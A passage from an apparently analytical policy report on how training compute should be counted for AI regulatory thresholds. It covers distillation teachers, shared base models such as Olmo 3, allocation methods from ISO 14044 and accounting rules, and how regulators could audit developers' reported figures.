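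In the example, the teacher's training makes up 76% of the full count, which is too large to leave out as negligible. Almost any percentage cut-off would remove filtering, which makes up 0.2%, even though good filtering can save far more computation than it uses. A cut-off for predicting capability would therefore need to consider an activity's effect as well as its size.

The standard also requires the divided shares to add up to the original amount, which rules out counting the full amount for every student. Before dividing anything, though, an analyst should try to break the shared process into parts that each serve one product, or widen the study to cover all the products together. A lab's logs can show which student each batch of soft labels was for, so the compute used to generate them is easy to separate, but the teacher's pre-training is not. Widening the study gives a total of 1.9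 × 10^26 operations for the teacher and its four students, which describes the lab's project well but doesn't give a figure for any one model.

Erben and colleagues use a similar approach for models made by merging the weights of several specialists, counting the shared base once and adding each specialist's separate training. In the earlier example of four specialists trained from one base, merging their weights would give a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the lab instead distilled the specialists into a student, the count would leave out their separate training, although the lab did the same work to train them.

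Under ISO 14044, analysts who cannot avoid dividing inputs among products should look for a physical relationship, meaning how the inputs change with the amount of each product. A teacher's training has no such relationship with its students, because it takes 8.4 × 10^25 operations whether the lab then trains one student or forty.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Geographical, technological and temporal delimitations in LCA* distinguishes joint production, where products come out in fixed proportions, from combined production, where the producer can vary each one separately. Teaching is combined production, because the lab can label more text for one student without labelling more for the others. For such cases, the agency recommends modelling a change in one product's output while the others stay the same. In the example, that gives the added compute of 2.65 × 10^25.

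The standard allows division by economic value as a last resort. Suppose the four students earn $400 million, $300 million, $200 million and $100 million. The best seller would be assigned 40% of the teacher's training, for a total of 6.0 × 10^25, and the worst seller 10%, for a total of 3.5 × 10^25, even if all four were equally capable.

When several methods seem suitable, analysts must show how the choice affects the result. Here the totals range from 2.65 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, so the choice determines whether the total exceeds California's threshold. Specialists haven't settled on which method to use. An amendment from ISO (2020) added an annex on allocation, but the foreword to BSI's *BS EN ISO 14044:2006+A2:2020* (2020) warns that readers could think the annex contradicts the standard's order of preference.

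### Teachers as recycled metal

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) applies these ideas directly to distillation. Watershed, a sustainability software company, announced this framework in August 2026 for companies that want to estimate the emissions from the AI services they buy. The framework compares distillation to recycling aluminium. A manufacturer that uses recycled metal counts the energy needed to reprocess it, but not the energy of the original smelting. Similarly, the computation used to run the teacher is counted toward the student, while the computation used to train the teacher is counted only toward the teacher. The framework describes rewarding distillation in this way as an advantage, since students need less computation to train.

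The analogy is weak where a lab builds a teacher mainly to train other models, because smelters don't make aluminium in order to produce scrap. Scrap also gets used up, whereas a lab can copy a teacher's outputs for any number of students. ISO 14044 also doesn't require the first product to carry the whole environmental burden of the original smelting. Under the standard, several products may have to share the burden of extracting and processing raw materials, and the number of later uses is one possible basis for dividing it. For a teacher, that basis would give something close to an equal split.

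The framework also treats a trained model as a capital good, like a machine in a factory, and spreads its training emissions over all the tokens it handles. For a frontier model it assumes 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 100 trillion tokens, or 0.1 kilograms per million tokens. It assigns emissions to a business customer's tokens at this rate. If it did the same for a student model, the 25 trillion tokens in the example would account for 2,500 tonnes, a quarter of the teacher's training emissions. It is hard to see why the framework assigns part of those emissions to a customer but none to a student that uses the teacher far more heavily.

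No frontier developer publishes its models' lifetime token counts. In the framework's example of a small financial company, training makes up between 32% and 56% of the estimated footprint, depending on the assumed count. The framework therefore recommends reporting training on a separate line until the field agrees on a method. This would work well for teachers too. A lab could report the teacher's training once, undivided, beside the student's own figures, and readers could divide it by whichever method suited their purpose.

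### Shared work in Olmo 3

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the compute used to develop a real set of models that share a base. The Allen Institute for AI built its Olmo 3 models in two sizes, each with a reasoning version called Think and an instruction-following version called Instruct. At the larger size, with 32 billion parameters, the shared base took about 1,121,000 GPU-hours. Think then took 97,000 more and Instruct 7,000. The table shows four ways to divide the base's GPU-hours.

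| Treatment of the shared base | Think, GPU-hours | Instruct, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Charged in full to both | 1,217,000 | 1,128,000 |
| Split equally | 657,000 | 568,000 |
| Split in proportion to later training | 1,140,000 | 84,000 |
| Charged to neither | 97,000 | 7,000 |

Instruct's total varies by a factor of nearly 160. The size of the shared part depended on an experimental result. One stage of fine-tuning used reasoning examples, but the developers kept it for both Think and Instruct because it also improved Instruct's mathematics and coding.

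The EU would count this base model's training in full toward both versions, and California's definition appears to do the same, because both versions inherit its weights. Neither divides a base model's training among the models built on it. Double counting can't be the reason for leaving out a teacher, since these laws already allow it for shared bases.

Experiments are harder to assign. They took 82% of the project's GPU-hours, not counting data generation, or 4.6 hours for every hour of the final runs. Applying that ratio to every stage would be misleading. Morrison and colleagues report that experiments took 68.5% of the hours in pre-training, or about 2 hours per final hour, but 97.5% in the later stage where the team tested mixtures of data, or 39 hours per final hour. Dividing the hours by stage first, which would be the preferred approach under ISO 14044, avoids assigning experiments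 on data to pre-training.

A fixed ratio would also soon be out of date. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that development took 680,000 of 1.65 million hours, or about 41%, for an earlier series of models from the same institute.

Generating synthetic data and filtering prompts for the whole Olmo 3 family emitted an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. The data work ran on different chips, so its chip-hours aren't directly comparable with those of the final runs.

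### Datasets and teachers in company accounts

Accountants deal with shared costs by classifying them as expenses or assets. A company deducts an expense from profit straight away but spreads the cost of an asset over the years it expects to use the asset, a practice called amortisation.

The United States has no accounting standard written for AI. According to the accounting firm Crowe's guide *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a company that buys data for research and development must expense it at once unless the data has an "alternative future use" beyond the project. The exception covers only things bought from others. A company must also expense the costs of collecting, cleaning and labelling data for a research programme, whether employees or contractors do the work. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets the US rules, revised its guidance on software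 in 2025 but chose not to clarify how the existing rules apply to training data.

*Accounting for AI Data and Consumption Cost* (Kruger, 2026) recommends recording purchased data that several models use as an asset, amortising it over its useful life and allocating the cost to the projects that use it. Suppose a lab pays $60 million for a dataset with a useful life of three years. It would record a cost of $20 million a year, or $5 million for each of four projects if it divided the cost equally. A fifth project would reduce each share to $4 million. The lab would probably expense the whole $60 million at once if the licence allowed only one model, or if it had spent the money on building an identical dataset itself. The dataset's value in the accounts therefore depends on the licence and on who made it, although neither affects what a model can learn from it.

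A teacher trained in-house doesn't qualify for the exception for purchased assets. Under the rules for internal software, a company can record some training costs as an asset once it has committed the funding and will probably finish the project. But according to Crowe, work to find out whether an approach is viable is research, which stays an expense even if the project succeeds. For financial years starting after December 15, 2027, the revised guidance will also make companies wait to record an asset while the software has novel functions not yet proved through testing, as a frontier teacher often will.

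A teacher may therefore have little or no value left in the accounts when its student's training begins, so using it would add almost nothing to the student's recorded cost. A regulator who relied on these accounts could miss the teacher's cost entirely, even though the lab had paid it in full a year earlier.

The record-keeping rules would be more useful to a regulator. Kruger says a company has to link its AI usage costs to particular work and can't simply spread them across its projects. Crowe advises companies to document the purpose of data when they buy it, because changing the description later could lead to a material misstatement. A lab could likewise record, before training a teacher, which models the teacher is meant to teach.

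### When division makes sense

Dividing a cost works best when using a resource for one purpose leaves less of it for others. The 2025 study of the earlier Olmo models spread the emissions from making a GPU over an assumed life of four years, or about 13 grams of carbon dioxide per hour. An hour spent on one model can't be spent on another, so it is reasonable to assign each model the emissions for the hours it used. A company's money is limited in the same way, and a manager who wants to know whether four student models together justified the price of their teacher needs to divide that price somehow.

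In the example, an equal split lowers the first student's total from 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.75 × 10^25 once the lab has trained three more students, even though the first student's weights and abilities haven't changed. If the threshold were 10^26, the lab would no longer have the duties that apply above it for that model, for a reason unrelated to the model's risks. ISO 14044 was never meant for this, and its opening section excludes contractual and regulatory uses.

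A law with a compute threshold should therefore count the same amount of a teacher's training toward the first student as toward the fortieth.

For a competitor that wants to repeat the work and can't get access to the teacher, the compute per student depends on how many students it builds. Building one would take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, however many the original lab had trained. Building all four would take 1.9 × 10^26, or 4.75 × 10^25 each, so the equal split is the right figure only for a competitor that wants all four.

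## Whether a fuller count can be measured and audited

Any method of counting or dividing compute works only if the developer knows how much each activity used and someone else can check the figure. Developers can record most of the compute they use for their own dataset work and teacher-model training if they start early enough. The compute used for work they buy from other companies is much harder to count, and regulators have few ways to check any of these figures.

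### Chip time and architecture

The European Commission lets developers estimate compute from their hardware or from the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation.

According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% when training language models. In one of the Commission's examples, a 1-billion-parameter language model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

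By the architecture method's formula, 6 × N × D, the model in the example would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use 6.5 × 10^23 operations, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. The Commission doesn't name the model. Its utilisation may have been far below 50%, or the chip-hours may include other work, such as running a teacher, but we can't tell which from the chip-hours alone.

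The two methods usually agree better than that. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They would require developers to report both estimates and then take the geometric mean (the square root of their product). For estimates of 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.18 × 10^25. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 1.17 × 10^25. The choice matters only when the estimates are far apart. If they differ tenfold, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.8 times.

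A regulator could also use the gap between the estimates as a check. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. But this check can't detect an activity that a lab leaves out of both estimates, such as training the teacher model, because the estimates can still agree.

### Which method suits datasets and teachers

Erben and colleagues mostly prefer the hardware method because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. It also suits a full count of a lab's own work, since the lab can add up the hardware hours it used to filter data, generate data, and train the teacher and student models.

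The lab would still need a separate utilisation figure for each activity. Essential AI's labelling used 3.2% as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3's training but only 0.7% as many operations, so applying V3's operations per chip-hour to the labelling would overstate its operation count more than fourfold.

The EU's rule includes running a teacher to generate private data but not training the teacher. The architecture method works better for a rule like this because the developer can calculate each activity separately. Current tools can't measure utilisation for each process, so hardware records can't separate two jobs that share a chip. A lab that trains a teacher and student together might have only one set of chip-hours for both.

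For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques from the count. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own proposal, which excludes dataset filtering and the generation of reusable synthetic data.

### Discarded text and closed models

Suppose a developer keeps D tokens of synthetic text, which are a fraction r of everything the generator wrote. If the generator has N parameters, writing the text took about

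2 × N × D ÷ r

operations. For the invented 100-billion-parameter teacher, with 500 billion kept tokens, this is 10^24 operations if the developer kept a tenth of the text and 10^25 if it kept a hundredth. The second figure equals the EU's entire threshold. The size of the finished dataset is the same in both cases, so an auditor can't work out r from it.

Erben and colleagues regard these variable rejection rates as a reason not to count data generation. But a lab that generates its own data can have its servers count every token they produce, including those it later rejects. Counting is much harder for data the lab bought, or generated before it began keeping such records. Labs could also keep the rejected text for an auditor to sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that storing data for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing it with a 70-billion-parameter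 model.

Datasets built with many outside models are also hard to count. For a private dataset built like UltraFeedback, which drew on 17 models, a developer would need each model's parameter count, and companies with closed models often don't publish it. An upper limit may be enough if the dataset is small. Suppose a dataset contains 1 billion tokens, every model used a trillion parameters per token, and the developer kept only a tenth of the text. Writing all the text, including what was discarded, took 2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2% of the EU's threshold, so the models' exact sizes hardly matter. With the same assumptions, a dataset of 500 billion tokens would have taken 10^25 operations, which equals the threshold, and the developer would need better information.

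These limits cover only the compute used to run the outside models. A developer seldom has enough information to set a similar limit on the compute used to train a closed model.

### Estimates and itemised reports

Casper and colleagues would let developers use reasonable estimates when they can't get precise figures. For example, a developer that pays to query a closed model could estimate the compute used from the market price of computing. They compare this to accountants' estimates of an asset's fair value. However, as with Claude's answers, an estimate of operations based on a bill could be wrong by a factor of more than 100. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish acceptable methods and error margins.

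They also want developers to explain their estimates in an auditable report, with an entry for each activity in data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. The table shows how a lab might complete one entry for the earlier example's 400-billion-parameter teacher, which generated 10 trillion tokens. The cost assumes 20% utilisation and $2 per H100 hour.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
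| Activity and purpose | The teacher wrote training text for the student |
| Reliance on open resources | None, because the lab trained the teacher itself |
| Done only to reduce risk | No |
| Estimates used | Utilisation, based on a sample of server records |
| Calculation | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 |
| Final compute and cost | 8 × 10^24 operations, about $22 million |

Such a report would be useful even if regulators never agreed on what to count, because anyone with access to it could add up the entries that belong in a narrow, European or full count.

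Erben and colleagues' list of records covers the chips used in each training phase, their utilisation, the training time, the architecture, and the method and assumptions behind the estimate. An auditor could use these records to recalculate the estimate for a training run, but the list doesn't include separate figures for datasets or teacher models.

### A limit on cost as well as compute

Casper and colleagues want a model to be covered if it exceeds either a cost limit or a compute limit. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required a model trained from scratch to exceed both, so their cost tests could only reduce the number of models covered. If exceeding either limit were enough, a developer would gain less by switching between human-written and machine-written data.

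Erben and colleagues see little advantage in cost thresholds. Regulators would have to keep adjusting them as computing gets cheaper, and developers have no standard way to decide whether salaries and experiments belong in the cost.

These are good reasons not to replace a compute limit with a cost limit, but weaker reasons not to add a cost limit alongside it, since a model above the compute limit would still be covered if the cost limit became too lenient. A cost limit would do little about distillation from another company's model, because the teacher's answers can be cheap to buy. It would do more to capture spending on expensive licences and human-written data.

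### How much a developer can leave out

The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring some of the smaller calculations inside a model. Even the usual 6 × N × D formula can be off by more than that. According to Erben and colleagues, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

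The Commission allows an error of 30% if the developer uses its best judgement and documents its assumptions and uncertainties. Erben and colleagues would not require detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total. They chose 20% because it is slightly above the error that remains after averaging the two measurement methods.

A developer that knows generating its synthetic data took 25% as much compute as training can't leave that compute out just because its estimate would still fall within the Commission's 30% margin. But a regulator might struggle to tell a deliberate omission from an honest error.

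The table treats each percentage as if it were a cut-off for omitting data work. The first three rows compare the chip time with that of a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

| Data work | Size compared with training | Below 5% | Below 20% of the total | Below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring pages for FineWeb-Edu | 0.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing FineWeb's filters | 2.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
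| Labelling Essential-Web | 3.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing phi-4's synthetic data | 25% | No | Borderline | Yes |
| One model's share of producing SYNTH | 180% | No | No | No |

Phi-4 is borderline because its data work adds 25% to the training compute, which makes it exactly 20% of the combined total. All three tolerances apply to omitted activities combined, so a developer couldn't leave out many small ones on the grounds that each was minor. If one developer did the work in the first three rows, the combined 6.3% would exceed the Forum's limit.

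Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size matter little because thresholds differ by factors of ten, which is true for most models but not for one close to a threshold. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations but has left out 20% of the true total, the true total is 1.125 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. It would be safer to waive detailed records for minor work but still include a rough estimate of its operations in the total.

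### Work done only for safety

Casper and colleagues would exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, if it doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. They worry that counting such work would discourage it. They acknowledge that developers may present capability work as safety work, so they would require an auditable justification for each exemption.

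Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety techniques because these techniques are often hard to separate from work on capabilities and can themselves improve a model. One operation on a dataset can serve both purposes. Kaddour's clustering of the Pile, for instance, made it possible to remove pornography along with duplicates and website menus. There is no obvious way to decide how much of the clustering was for safety.

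The exemption would probably change very little for data filtering. A classifier for abuse material would presumably cost about as little to run as the one that scored FineWeb. Counting that cost would rarely push a frontier model over a threshold, so it is unlikely to discourage developers from filtering.

The exemption could matter much more for reinforcement learning. A lab might train one expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation, as Beam's developers did, and claim that much of the training was for safety. An auditor would have trouble disproving that claim.

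The EU's rule is more workable because it doesn't require judging a developer's motives. It exempts purely diagnostic work but counts any work that updates the weights, including refusal training. If a lab later trains the model on private synthetic text produced during red-teaming, it should count the compute used to generate that text, because the work is no longer purely diagnostic.

### Checking the figures

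*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on developers' own figures. None has an independent technical way to check those figures, find undisclosed training runs, or tell whether a developer used distillation to stay below a threshold.

Cloud companies could help audit a fuller count because they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A large training run is easy to spot when it uses tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network. Data generation can use smaller, separate groups of chips, so it may look much the same as answering users' questions. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which limits what the EU can demand.

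They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. These should include some distilled models, but would also include models trained on good data or with better methods. A regulator could use this method to choose which models to investigate, but would then need the developer's records to find out why they perform so well.

Datasets are harder to trace than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that AI chips are relatively specialised and take up a lot of space, while datasets are physically small and similar ones are used in smaller projects. Staff may be the best source of information about which teacher model or dataset a lab used, so Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

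### First requests under the EU rules

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to record the compute, training time and energy used, and to give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them.

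According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says the AI Office expects them to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk and to have prepared their documentation. Checking the compute criterion requires an estimate of cumulative compute, but developers don't have to publish that estimate, so there is little public evidence of how they count synthetic data in practice. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply fully.

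Developers do have to publish a summary of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) lists the fields in the official template. A developer must state whether it created or commissioned synthetic data, name any general-purpose models used that are on the market, and give information about any other models used, including its own unreleased ones. The section on synthetic data has no field for the number of tokens or operations. Readers could therefore learn that an unreleased teacher model generated some of a student's training text, but not how much. Adding the number of tokens generated, including those rejected, would make the summary far more useful for counting compute.

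The AI Office would have limited time to check longer reports. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 operations by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. If the number were near the top of that range, the unit couldn't audit every dataset and teacher model, and a broader count would push still more models over the threshold.

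### Incentives and burden

A narrow count gives developers an incentive to move work outside it. Many would use distillation anyway because it makes products cheaper, but the law gives developers near a threshold another reason to do so. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition can encourage designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

A broad count creates its own incentives. A developer has a reason to buy human writing if the count includes machine-written data, and to use a public teacher, even when a private one would work better, if the count exempts open resources. These choices seem less harmful than hiding a large teacher, since a regulator can still see most of the computation the developer used.

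The main burden is keeping records for each activity. Large developers already track their computing closely because it is expensive, though Erben and colleagues expect regulators would need more formal records. A smaller company that uses data from many outside models would find this harder, because it may have to reconstruct records of work it never controlled.

Itemised reports would also contain trade secrets. Details of a lab's filters, data mixture and teacher could help a competitor copy its methods, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge the security risk of sharing such information with regulators. Chip-hours reveal less than parameter counts and dataset sizes, so a lab could submit total chip-hours for each activity and keep the details available for inspection. It needn't submit a log for every chip. Erben and colleagues note that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster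 of 100,000 chips, so individual logs would be unwieldy.

Regulators could reduce the work further by first asking developers for a rough upper limit. The hypothetical 10-billion-parameter student is below the EU's threshold even on a full count, so an itemised report would add little. The 70-billion-parameter student in the later example falls below the threshold on a narrow count but far above it on a full one, so the regulator would need the itemised entries.
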